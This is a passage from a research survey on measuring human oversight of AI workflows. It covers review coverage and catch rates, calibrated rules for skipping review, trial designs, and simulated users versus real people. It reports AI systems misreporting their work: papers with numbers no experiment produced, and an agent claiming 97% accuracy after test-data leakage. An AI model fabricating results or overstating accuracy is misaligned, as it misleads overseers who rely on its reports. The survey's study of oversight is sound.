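Participants who only looked at the final outputs were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet, and assumed the task had worked. Participants who compared sources, such as the prompt and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. However, participants chose how to check, so the more careful ones may also have done better for other reasons.

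The study included no correct runs, so it can't measure false alarms. Someone who called every run a failure would have scored 100%, and the graph may have made people more suspicious as well as better informed. The catch rates may also be higher than in normal use, since Wu and colleagues explicitly asked for a judgment. Even so, the results make it hard to assume that a person will recognise a failed chain from its last output.

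### How much people inspect

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops.)

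Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The interruptions fit that interpretation, but many had nothing to do with errors. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A model assigned these reasons, and nobody inspected the sessions by hand.

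The same study looked at individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Human involvement may therefore be lower where mistakes are more likely. A model also assigned these labels, without access to any later review in a customer's own software.

By August 2026, according to Anthropic, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention. But a 97% approval rate alone is not evidence of fatigue, because nearly all the requests may have been harmless. Users did push back on larger decisions, rejecting 39%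 of the plans the agent proposed.

None of these figures measures check coverage. People may click "approve" without reading the command, or switch approvals off and still read all the code at the end. To measure coverage, an evaluator would have to record which outputs people open and for how long, or ask them about the content afterwards.

People may also inspect less because there is too much to inspect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. After ten months, the company was approaching the target, and around 90% of pull requests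 were labelled as written by AI.

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. If the number of outputs doubles and reviewers' time stays the same, they can inspect only half of the outputs or spend half as long on each. With the formula and rates used earlier, halving coverage from 100% to 50% would reduce the share of clean 20-step runs from 82% to 54%.

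Yet He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, or in fixes after merging. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer did, the AI-written code may have contained fewer errors, or some faults may not have come to light yet. An approval without comment can also follow a careful reading. The study shows a clear change in who reviews the code, but it can't show what happened to the catch rate. It covers only one company, which had enthusiastic management and no limits on AI use.

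### Estimating how much work people hand over

Coverage and catch rate describe the checks but not how much of the work the person still does. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, propose a measure of this. They record a person's screen and keystrokes while she works with an AI tool, and software divides the recording into n steps. For each step that involved the tool, a language model estimates what steps an average person would have taken without it. Replacing the assisted steps with these estimates gives a hypothetical workflow of m steps, and the score is

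(m − n)/m,

the share of steps that the tool saved. Suppose the analyst's recording has 40 steps, ten of them with AI help, and each of those ten would have taken three steps by hand. Then m is 60 and the score is 20/60, or 33%. (These numbers are invented.)

The result depends on estimating the steps of a workflow that never took place. Human judges rated over 85% of a sample of these steps as plausible. The score also fell, as it should, when the researchers removed AI-assisted steps from the recordings. But every step counts equally, so designing a database contributes as much as renaming a file.

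To test a measure of reliance on AI, Padmakumar and colleagues had 40 freelance developers build small web applications with AI tools of their choice. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a good measure should give the one-hour group higher scores. That group averaged 0.451, compared with 0.308 for the four-hour group (p = 0.018). The tools also wrote a larger share of the one-hour group's code, though this difference was less clear (p = 0.072). Developers with one hour reused AI output directly more often (25.6% of labelled interactions, compared with 11.9%) and rejected it less often (15.6%, compared with 22.8%). An evaluator who gives reviewers unlimited time may therefore measure more scrutiny than they would apply before a deadline.

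Someone can have a high reliance score and still check the work, for example by handing over all the drafting but verifying every figure. To see whether developers who relied more on the tool understood their own programs less, the researchers asked them ten questions about how those programs worked. Those with higher reliance scores did slightly worse, but the correlation was only −0.145, which could easily arise by chance with 40 people. It strengthened to −0.440 after the researchers left out a group with moderate to high reliance scores and good answers. Removing the people who least fit a trend makes almost any trend look stronger, so this is weak evidence for a general limit on safe reliance. Some of the excluded developers had used the tool for features they didn't know how to build, and may have learned from it.

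### Deciding which outputs can skip review

When people can't check every output, it makes sense to skip those least likely to be wrong, as some companies already do. But it is hard to know how far to trust a model's confidence rating. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) uses expert judgments to decide how far to trust it before the system goes into service.

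In the workflows they study, one model proposes an answer and a second, the verifier, scores it and gives feedback. The first model can then revise its answer and try again. A release rule sets the score an answer must reach and the number of attempts allowed. The first answer to reach the score goes out without human review, and if none does, the task goes to a person. The organisation chooses among the possible rules as follows:

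1. Run the workflow on pilot tasks, each with a randomly assigned passing score.
2. Ask experts whether each answer that passed is right or wrong.
3. For each rule, count the answers it would have released (R) and the errors among them (B), and calculate how likely B or fewer errors would be if the true error rate were at the organisation's limit.
4. Approve the rules for which this probability is very small, with a correction for testing many rules at once.
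5. Use the approved rule that releases the most answers. If no rule passes, people review everything.

With a 5% error limit and 90% confidence, a single rule would pass after 45 released answers without an error, because 0.95^45 is just under 10%. The test requires more answers per rule if it covers 30 rules together or if any answer contains an error.

Cho and Sun tried the method on questions about financial reports, with the same limit and confidence. They repeated the selection 30 times for each number of expert judgments and tested the chosen rules on 1,000 other questions. With 1,000 judgments, the workflow released an average of 2.5% of answers without review. With 5,000, it released 24.17%, and about 1.2% of those were wrong. The average rose mainly because the method approved the same strict rule, which released a quarter of the answers, in 29 of 30 repetitions instead of 3. Most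 of the judgments had gone to answers that only looser passing scores would release, so they added no evidence for the strict rule.

Without expert judgments, a firm might release answers that score highly several times in a row. Cho and Sun tested six such rules. Four released between 77% and 87% of answers but exceeded the 5% error limit, with rates from 5.7% to 8.2%. The other two stayed within the limit but released almost no answers.

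Choosing outputs this way lets fewer errors through unreviewed than the basic coverage formula predicts. After ten attempts, about 11% of all answers in the study were still wrong. If the firm had skipped review for a random 24% of the answers, unreviewed errors would have affected about 2.7% of all tasks. With the calibrated rule, they affected about 0.3%.

The guarantee holds only while the models and the mix of tasks stay the same, so an update to either model means starting again. It also depends on the experts' judgments being correct. In the financial test, no panel of experts read the thousands of answers; the judgments came from a benchmark's reference answers, a grading program and corrections by the researchers. Real experts would see each answer before judging it and could overlook errors, as other reviewers do. If they caught only 60% of the errors and raised no false alarms,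 a rule that seemed to meet the 5% limit could have a true error rate of 8.3%. An organisation should therefore measure its experts' catch rate before relying on such a rule.

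## Trials of whole workflows with people in them

A catch rate describes only one part of a checked run. To measure an assistant's effect on the finished work, an evaluator can randomly choose who works with it and then compare the results. The groups differ at the start only by chance, so a difference at the end that is too large to be chance is an effect of the assistant. In a workflow, the evaluator can randomize at several levels, from a single step to a whole team, and randomizing at each level measures a different effect.

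### What chance decides

Suppose the city transport office wants to know whether its analysts should use the assistant. It has four options:

| Chance decides for each ... | The comparison measures ... |
|---|---|
| Step, whether the assistant makes a suggestion | the effect of one suggestion on someone who also gets suggestions at some other steps |
| Session, whether the assistant is available | the effect of one day with the assistant on someone who works without it on other days |
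| Person, whether she has the assistant at all | the effect of working with it throughout, including what she learns and what she stops practising |
| Team, whether its members have the assistant | the same, plus the effects that colleagues have on one another |

An assistant could do well in tests of single steps but badly in a trial of the whole workflow with people in it. Each suggestion may save an analyst a few minutes while she gradually stops checking figures she used to check, and that lapse may take weeks to appear.

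If the office randomises analysts within a team, colleagues can affect each other's results. An analyst with the assistant may write twice as many drafts, which a colleague without it then has to review. The extra reviewing slows down the comparison group and makes the assistant look better than it is. If the analyst shares the assistant's outline with that colleague, the comparison group benefits, which makes the assistant look worse than it is. Randomising whole teams largely avoids both problems, but it needs many teams.

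An evaluator can also combine levels. The protocol *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes trials of an app for people with chronic pain. The first assigns each participant to the app with or without its timed prompts for four weeks, mainly to see how often the conditions for a prompt occur and how people respond. A later 12-week trial assigns prompts repeatedly within each person.

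### The effect of one suggestion

That second design, the *micro-randomised trial*, comes from health research. It repeatedly randomises whether the same person receives a prompt. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) presented it as a way to develop apps that try to give the right help at the right time. According to the review *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, micro-randomised trials focus on the short-term response to each prompt, while ordinary randomised trials focus on distant outcomes.

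Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, gave exact definitions for both kinds of effect. For the ridership report, let A_t be 1 if the assistant makes a suggestion at step t and 0 if it doesn't, let Ā_{t−1} be the record of earlier suggestions, and let Y_{t+1} be the quality of the output that follows. The immediate effect, which they call *proximal*, is

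E[ Y_{t+1}(Ā_{t−1}, 1) − Y_{t+1}(Ā_{t−1}, 0) ].

The average effect of a suggestion is the average difference between the output after a suggestion and the output the same person would have produced without one, given the same earlier suggestions. Nobody can observe both outputs for one person at one step. But because suggestions are randomized, the steps without a suggestion show, on average, what would have happened at the other steps without one. If the probability of a suggestion is the same at every step, the estimate is the difference between the two averages. If the probability varies, for example because the assistant makes suggestions more often for calculations than for prose, the evaluator also has to weight each outcome. The weight is the inverse of the probability that the step was assigned what it got, whether a suggestion or none.

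The *lag-k effect* is the effect of a suggestion on the outcome k steps later, rather than on the next outcome. Suggestions continue at the trial's usual rate during those steps. When the outcome is the finished report, the lag-k effect measures how one suggestion at step t changes the report, including through its influence on the steps in between.

Immediate and later effects can differ in size. Boruvka and colleagues discuss BASICS-Mobile, a smartphone app for college students who drink heavily and smoke. If the app suggests another activity in the afternoon, the suggestion may have no effect until the student follows it in the evening.

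The two effects can even have opposite signs. Suppose a suggestion for the table at step 9 raises the table's average quality from 70 to 80 points but lowers the finished report's from 68 to 66, because an analyst who didn't build the table herself overlooks later sentences that contradict it. (All numbers used to illustrate the formulas are invented.) If both scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a standard test needs about 36 reports in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at step 9. The same chance of detecting the loss in the report requires almost 900 in each group, so most trials would find the gain but miss the loss.

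Both effects also depend on how often the assistant makes suggestions during the trial. An analyst who gets suggestions at half of the steps stays in practice, but may not if they come at every step. Boruvka and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report the distribution of treatments along with every estimated effect. For the same reason, adding up 20 immediate effects doesn't give the effect of having the assistant for a whole report.

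An average can also hide opposite effects in different situations. *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* tested phone notifications that encouraged new doctors to walk more. A week of notifications added an estimated 165 steps a day when the previous week's average was 5,625, but reduced steps by an estimated 60 a day when it was 12,100. An assistant's suggestions might similarly help an analyst who is stuck and distract one who is working well. Evaluators can detect this only if they record the state of the work before each suggestion.

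### Learning and carry-over within one person

People differ a lot in skill, so a trial can compare each person with herself. In a *crossover trial*, each analyst writes one report with the assistant and one without, and half of them start with the assistant. This design fails if writing the first report changes how an analyst writes the second.

Suppose a report takes ten hours without the assistant and seven with it. Practice makes everyone's second report an hour faster. Analysts who start with the assistant also keep its outline, which saves them another two hours when they later work alone.

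| Order | First report | Second report | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without, then with | 10 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| With, then without | 7 hours | 7 hours | None |

The average apparent saving is two hours, although the assistant really saves three. Balancing the order cancelled the effect of practice, which is the same in both groups, but not the effect of the outline, because only one group had it. Comparing only the first reports gives the right answer, but the evaluator is then comparing different people again and needs more of them. A break between the two reports might let tiredness or a habit fade, but the writer would still have the outline.

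In other cases, the evaluator wants to measure change over time. Chen, Schnabel and colleagues (2022), in *HINT*, argue that many failures of human-AI collaboration appear only after several interactions. In their testing method, paid online participants complete a series of sessions with a prototype while the AI's behaviour changes according to a plan. Sessions with the AI feature switched off can provide a baseline. *HINT* cites earlier work by Bansal and colleagues, who found that a more accurate update can disrupt a team by introducing errors that its users don't expect. For example, a user may have learned that an assistant is weak on dates but reliable on sums, so she checks the dates. If a new version reverses that pattern, she may catch fewer errors at first, even if the assistant makes fewer. A trial with newcomers wouldn't detect this problem.

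Effects can also wear off. *Effectiveness of gamified team competition as mHealth intervention for medical interns* randomised team competitions week by week. In the first week, a sleep competition added 9.8 minutes of sleep a day, but the estimate fell by 1.9 minutes with each further week, so the fitted line reached zero around week six. A one-week trial of the sleep competition would have shown the benefit but not its decline. The effect of a walking competition fell from 185 extra steps a day in the first week to 26 in the twelfth, though that decline could be chance (p = 0.16). The benefit of an AI assistant could also shrink as its novelty fades, or grow as people learn what to ask it.

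### How many observations a trial has

An evaluator who records 50 sessions of 20 steps has 1,000 scores, but not 1,000 independent observations, because the steps of one session tend to succeed or fail together. The *intraclass correlation* ρ measures this as the share of the total variation that lies between sessions rather than within them. If each session has m steps, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be with independent steps by a factor called the *design effect*:

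1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 6.7, so the 1,000 steps give about as much information as 149 independent ones. If 80% of the steps were right, an evaluator who treated them as independent would report a margin of error of ±2.5 percentage points, when the correct margin is about ±6.4.

Longer sessions hardly help, because 50 sessions with ρ = 0.3 can never be equivalent to more than 50/0.3, or about 167, independent observations, however many steps each has. Spreading the same 1,000 steps over 100 sessions of ten helps more, raising the effective number to 270. If the 50 sessions come from only ten analysts, the effective number for the 50 sessions is even smaller, because sessions by the same analyst are also alike.

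The value of ρ varies between outcomes and can be high. In *Biofeedback and Digitalized Motivational Interviewing to Increase Daily Physical Activity*, differences between people accounted for 57.1% of the variation in daily step counts. At that value of ρ, 20 daily counts from each of 50 people would give about as much information as 84 independent counts.

The design effect applies in this form when the treatment stays the same throughout a session, as in a trial that randomises sessions or people. A micro-randomised trial compares steps within a session, so whatever the steps have in common cancels out. The variance of the comparison is multiplied by 1 − ρ if each session has equal numbers of steps with and without suggestions, the effect is the same for everyone, and a suggestion at one step doesn't affect later steps. The same 1,000 steps then give as much precision as about 1,430 independent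 ones. This is a good reason to randomise steps when the claim is about single suggestions. It doesn't help when the claim is about the finished report, because 50 sessions still produce only 50 reports.

### People and AI compared with either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of trials with people in them, but is now mainly of historical interest. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Combinations tended to fall short of that standard in tasks where people made decisions, and did significantly better in tasks where they created content. They also beat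 people alone where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

Comparing a combination of a person and an AI with the better of the two working alone sets a high standard. A hospital that will keep its doctors in any case needs to know whether they do better with the AI than without it, and the result of that comparison was favourable. Most of the experiments also tested separate decisions, such as whether a review was genuine, which are close to single steps. They therefore provide little evidence about a workflow of 20 steps in which each output affects the next, and the AI systems they used are now several generations old.

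Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluations at Work*, object to dividing credit between the user and the model. They argue that the user's knowledge shapes what the model produces, and the model's answers shape what the user does next, so researchers should evaluate the two as one system. Researchers can still run a trial. If they randomly assign who has the assistant, the difference in the finished work between the two groups is the effect of having it, even if nobody can separate the user's contribution from the model's.

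They also note that experiments in real workplaces are closest to actual work, but researchers often see only the finished product. Laboratory experiments let researchers observe more of the process, but the tasks are less realistic. In their own study of a financial valuation task, work that used more of the model's material was generally better. This association was weaker when the model's answers were incoherent or far from what the user already knew. It may not be causal, because people who worked more carefully may also have chosen better material from the model. To test whether unfamiliar information does harm, an evaluator would have to randomly assign who receives it.

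### Moving the human checkpoints

A trial can also keep the AI system the same and vary where people intervene. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AutoResearchClaw* with a system that turns a research idea into a paper in 23 stages. They ran ten machine learning topics in seven modes. At the chosen stages, the system received expert guidance scripted in advance rather than input from participating researchers, which is a simple way to simulate a user.

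The published acceptance rates cover only the runs that produced a valid paper. In the last column of the table, the invalid runs count as failures.

| Mode | Stages with guidance | Valid papers | Mean quality (1–10) | Papers scoring at least 5, of 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Pre-Experiment | 3 early ones | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | 3 late ones | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
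| Gate-Only | 3 fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| CoPilot | 6 early and late ones | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | 8 phase boundaries | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

CoPilot, with human guidance at six stages, did best. It produced seven acceptable papers, compared with five for Step-by-Step and two for Full-Auto. Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted guidance consistently beats both full autonomy and approval of every stage, but ten topics are too few to support "consistently". The difference between CoPilot and Full-Auto narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance in a standard exact test (p = 0.07), and the difference between CoPilot and Step-by-Step could easily be chance.

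The result for Step-by-Step is also hard to explain. Each mode received the same guidance at the stages it covered, and Step-by-Step covered all six of CoPilot's stages. It differed from CoPilot mainly in the approvals at the other stages, yet its papers scored about two points lower. Liu and colleagues suggest that these approvals added noise. They may be right, but chance variation between runs could produce the same gap. With real reviewers, approval fatigue could also lower the scores.

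Early and late guidance in CoPilot together raised quality by more than the sum of their separate gains. Compared with Full-Auto, early guidance alone raised mean quality by 0.25 points and late guidance alone by 1.05, but both together raised it by 3.24. Early guidance made experiments feasible, for instance by cutting a plan from 240 combinations of conditions to 60. Late guidance kept the paper's claims in line with its results, but it couldn't supply results that the experiments had failed to produce. The averages cover different sets of valid papers, so the exact gains are uncertain.

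One topic compared methods of cross-validation, a way of estimating how well a model will do on new data. In Full-Auto, the reported error in the estimates was exactly zero for all eight methods, which made the comparison meaningless. The system's automatic check of numbers passed the paper because the zeros were in the experiment's records. The guidance in CoPilot was to make sure the methods gave different results, and the finished paper could compare them.

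One weakness is that Liu and colleagues don't say who or what gave the scores in the table. In the cross-validation example, the scores of 4.0 and 8.0 came from the system's own quality gate, which was also one of CoPilot's six points of guidance. Another of their experiments shows how a score can mislead. Without the system's check for invented numbers, accepted papers rose from three to five out of ten, but a manual audit found that three of the five contained values that no experiment had produced.

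Guidance also seemed to matter more when finished papers were evaluated than when one stage was. On a separate test of the experiment stage alone, with 25 topics and two AI reviewers, CoPilot scored 0.648 and Full-Auto 0.596, a difference of about 9%. On finished papers, CoPilot's average was 80% higher. The scales, judges and sets of topics differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, the experiment score leaves out the writing stage, which had two of the six points of guidance.

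### A gated workflow in economics

*pAI-Econ-claude*, the system for economic theory, involved real researchers at its checkpoints. Two blinded judges, a model and a human economist, both preferred the full workflow in four of the five tasks and the plain request in the other. On a scale from 1 to 5, usefulness averaged 3.1 for the full workflow and 2.6 for the plain request.

When two judges always agree, the second adds no information about how the workflow would do on other tasks. With ρ = 1 and m = 2, the design effect is 2, so their ten verdicts count as five. If the two configurations were equally good, one or the other would win at least four of five tasks by chance 37.5% of the time. The human judge also knew the authors personally, but had no part in designing the system or running the tasks.

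The clearest success came in the fourth task, where the researchers had planted a false premise by describing the American candy market as a monopoly. The plain request led to a model of a monopoly. In the full workflow, an automatic reality check rejected the premise, the researcher confirmed the change, and the system built a model with two competing firms. The full workflow scored 4.0 for usefulness, compared with 2.5 for the plain version. Without this task, its average advantage in usefulness would fall from 0.5 points to 0.25. How much this success matters in practice depends on how often real requests contain such errors.

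In the first task, on education and migration in China, both judges preferred the plain version. The workflow's checks flagged some of the risky assumptions, but the serious errors remained, and the simplified model was missing part of the economic mechanism.

The full workflow used 4.6 to 18 times as much of the subscription's usage allowance as the plain request, and more of the experts' time. An economist with that much extra time might have improved the plain version as well. A fairer trial would give both groups the same number of expert hours.

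### An evaluation in working vineyards

Some projects can't include a comparison group. In *Evaluating human-AI workflows for field research in viticulture*, Carvajal Janke, Jin and colleagues (2026) used an AI research system called Aleks during a disease control project in California. The vineyards had almost 300,000 vine positions across 140 hectares. In the first of two workflows, Aleks built a model to predict which vines would develop red leaves, a possible sign of viral disease. The scientists chose the data and the scale of the predictions, but didn't intervene while Aleks worked.

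Aleks reported that its model was 97% accurate. The scientists later found that Aleks had added artificial records before separating the training data from the test data, so the figure didn't show how well the model would do on new vines. They therefore compared the model's predictions for 2025 with records from vineyard staff who hadn't seen the predictions. The staff recorded red leaves on 869 vines with no earlier symptoms, and the model flagged only 32 of them.

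The model was almost useless for judging single vines but more useful for deciding where to look first. In simulations, the staff walked rows containing 45% of all vine positions and searched more closely wherever they found red leaves. This method found 85.8% of the new cases on average, and 94.1% when the model's scores also determined which rows came first. The gain came mostly from choosing between vineyard blocks, as the model ranked vines within a block hardly better than chance. The simulations cover one season at one site.

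The scientists had no time to build a competing model by hand, so nobody knows whether a hand-built model would have been better. The model-building run took 145 minutes, not counting data preparation or the later review. The scientists believe Aleks increased what the project could achieve, and they may be right, but the study can't show by how much.

The second workflow did include a human comparison, because Aleks and the scientists each planned which vines to test for viruses. The scientists sampled 97 of the 100 vines in their own plan and 41 of the 50 in Aleks's. Aleks gave no instructions for replacing vines that were missing or too young, and its plan spread the samples over 36 rows, compared with ten in the scientists' plan. Someone scoring only the written plan might have praised the even coverage without noticing the problem it caused in the field.

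All five infected vines were in the scientists' sample. This is only weak evidence that their plan was better at finding infections, since a sample of 41 vines with the same infection rate would include no infected ones about 11% of the time. The two plans also had different aims. The scientists wanted to find infected vines and concentrated on those with high scores, while Aleks was given only a general request to validate the model and had to infer the purpose.

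## Replacing the person with a simulated user

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so many evaluators use a *simulated user*, which is a rule or model that stands in for the person. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) recruited 107 online workers for 909 conversations with nine AI assistants. A worker's conversation cost $5.33 for solving a maths problem and $6.50 for writing a document, compared with about $0.10 when a language model took the worker's place.

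Results from people are also hard to repeat. When two workers wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the conversation differed in 78.5% of cases. An evaluator testing a new assistant next year will have to recruit different people, but can reuse the same simulated user and run thousands of conversations overnight.

But each simulated user has its own check coverage and catch rate, so the evaluator's choice of simulated user also determines how many of the assistant's errors go uncaught.

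### A corrector that never misses an error

In *interactive machine translation*, the system proposes a translation, the translator corrects the first error, and the system proposes a new ending for the text after it. To test such a system without a translator, the evaluator simulates one using a finished reference translation. The simulated translator accepts the proposal up to the first character that differs from the reference, types the correct character and requests a new ending. The *keystroke ratio* is the number of characters typed divided by the length of the reference.

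Suppose the German sentence is "Die Fahrgastzahlen sind 2021 stark gesunken" and the reference is "Ridership fell sharply in 2021." (The system's proposals are invented.)

| System's proposal | Part that matches the reference | Character typed |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger numbers fell sharply in 2021. | Nothing | R |
| Ridership fell in 2021. | Ridership fell | s |
| Ridership fell strongly in 2021. | Ridership fell s | h |
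| Ridership fell sharply in 2021. | Everything | None |

The rule types 3 characters, and the reference has 31, so the keystroke ratio is about 10%.

This corrector compares every character with the reference and repairs every difference, so its check coverage and catch rate are both 100%. The finished text always matches the reference, so the score measures only the effort of correcting, not the errors a real translator would overlook. Each proposal also continues from correct text, as in an isolated-step test.

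The ratio can still overestimate the effort. "Passenger numbers fell sharply in 2021" is a good translation that a person would probably have accepted without typing anything. The ratio can also underestimate the effort, because it leaves out the time needed to read four proposals. With real translators, someone who overlooks errors types less and gets a better score for a worse translation, so the evaluator also has to measure the quality of the text.

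Evaluators use a similar rule for *interactive image segmentation*, in which a person clicks on a picture to help software outline an object, such as a bus. The rule is to click in the middle of the largest area where the software's outline differs from a reference. Each click marks that spot as bus or background. The score is the number of clicks needed for the outline and the reference to overlap by a set amount, often 90%. Overlap is the area they share divided by the area that either covers. A person might instead click near an edge, correct a small but obvious error first, or stop when the outline looks good enough.

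### An approver that accepts everything

Some assistants wait for permission before they continue. To test them without a person, an evaluator can write a script that always answers "yes". The log would show an approval at every step, but the script would catch no errors, so the result would be the same as in an unchecked run, and the evaluator should report it as one.

Most real reviewers fall between the approver and the perfect corrector. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which puts them much closer to the approver.

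Neither script can hold a conversation or answer the assistant's questions.

### A language model as the customer

*τ-bench* (2024) tests customer service agents by having a language model play the customer. The model receives a written description of what the customer wants, and the agent has to get the details and the customer's permission through conversation. Most earlier tests gave the agent all the information in one instruction. The agent can look up and change records in a database, and it must follow the company's policies.

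The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and according to *MUA-RL* (2025), each has a single correct outcome. The agent succeeds if it leaves the database in exactly the right state and includes the required information in its replies. The benchmark therefore evaluates each session as a whole, and what the simulated customer mentions, leaves out or misunderstands affects the score.

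*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes later benchmarks that gave the simulated user a larger role. In UserBench, the user starts with a vague goal and reveals preferences gradually. In τ²-bench, the user can act as well as talk. In technical support, for example, the agent may have to guide a caller through changes on their own device.

### Simulated and real customers compared

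Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people for each task. They then had 31 simulated users play the customer in the same tasks, with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models as the customer, in up to 77.8% of tasks.

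The simulated customers tended to volunteer more information at the start and to cooperate when the agent made mistakes. GPT-4o's messages were also less often short (1.0%, compared with 29.0% of people's) and more often polite (49.0%, compared with 15.3%).

But a simulated user can sound unlike a person and still predict outcomes fairly well. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and, within each group, compared the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. When GPT-4o played the customer, the rates differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points, hardly more than the 8.1 points between one set of people and another. The average difference was 17.2 points for GPT-5.1, although its style was closer to that of real people.

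The participants also disagreed with the benchmark's own scoring. They considered 70.6% of its failures successful, and a third of its successes unsuccessful or only partly successful. They couldn't inspect the database, so some of them may have been wrong.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested one GPT-4o agent with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The study used 18 retail tasks at six levels of difficulty, measured by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. By design, the average success rate in those runs was 50%. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%, but the differences were larger at some levels of difficulty. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of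 the five.

Some of this could be chance, because the same five runs were used both to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates. A task with a true success rate of 30% will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time.

Other results in the study don't have this problem. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer raised the same agent's success rate across all 115 retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. The agent also succeeded more often with participants who spoke Standard American English (50.6%) than with those who spoke African American Vernacular English (39.4%), a difference that a test with one simulated customer would miss.

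The failures also had different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people, and the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2% respectively. A developer who studied only the failures with simulated users might work on the agent's database commands and overlook how it deals with misunderstandings.

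*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in 16 kinds of chatbot use. The simulated users did not reproduce the communication problems that real users introduce, which could make evaluations too optimistic.

### Do simulated users notice mistakes?

In a checked run, the simulated user should object to errors about as often as a person would. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses real conversations in which an assistant challenged or endorsed something the user believed. It compares the user's next message with one from a GPT-based simulator. The table gives the share of replies that disputed the assistant's position.

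| Assistant's position | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges the user, correct | 21% | 19% |
| Challenges the user, incorrect | 49% | 24% |
| Endorses the user's view, correct | 16% | 7% |
| Endorses the user's view, incorrect | 58% | 12% |

The simulator was much more likely to object when the assistant was wrong, while real users objected only slightly more often. With this simulator as the reviewer, the finished work would probably contain fewer errors than with real people. But the real users were ordinary chatbot users, and a professional responsible for the result may be more critical. Simulators also differ from one another, and Huang found that another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude reacted to challenges and endorsements much as people did.

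A simulator's catch rate also depends on what the evaluator includes in its prompt. The transport analyst may notice the false recovery in ridership because she remembers the empty buses. A model playing her has that information only if the prompt includes it, and it may then raise the point more readily than she would. Evaluators can test for this by planting the same faults for the simulator and for real analysts and comparing their catch rates.

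### Medical advice for simulated patients and real people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared models alone, models with simulated patients and models with members of the public. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case.

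The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. For each of up to two scenarios, participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group provided 600 responses.

In the simulated version, GPT-4o played a patient without medical knowledge and consulted each of the three models. It had ten conversations per scenario with each model, or 300 in all.

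| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models with simulated patients | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Models with real participants, each group | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The real participants did much worse than the models alone or the simulated patients. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

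The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations with real participants, probably because the participants had left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, participants began by giving incomplete information. Two participants given the same scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

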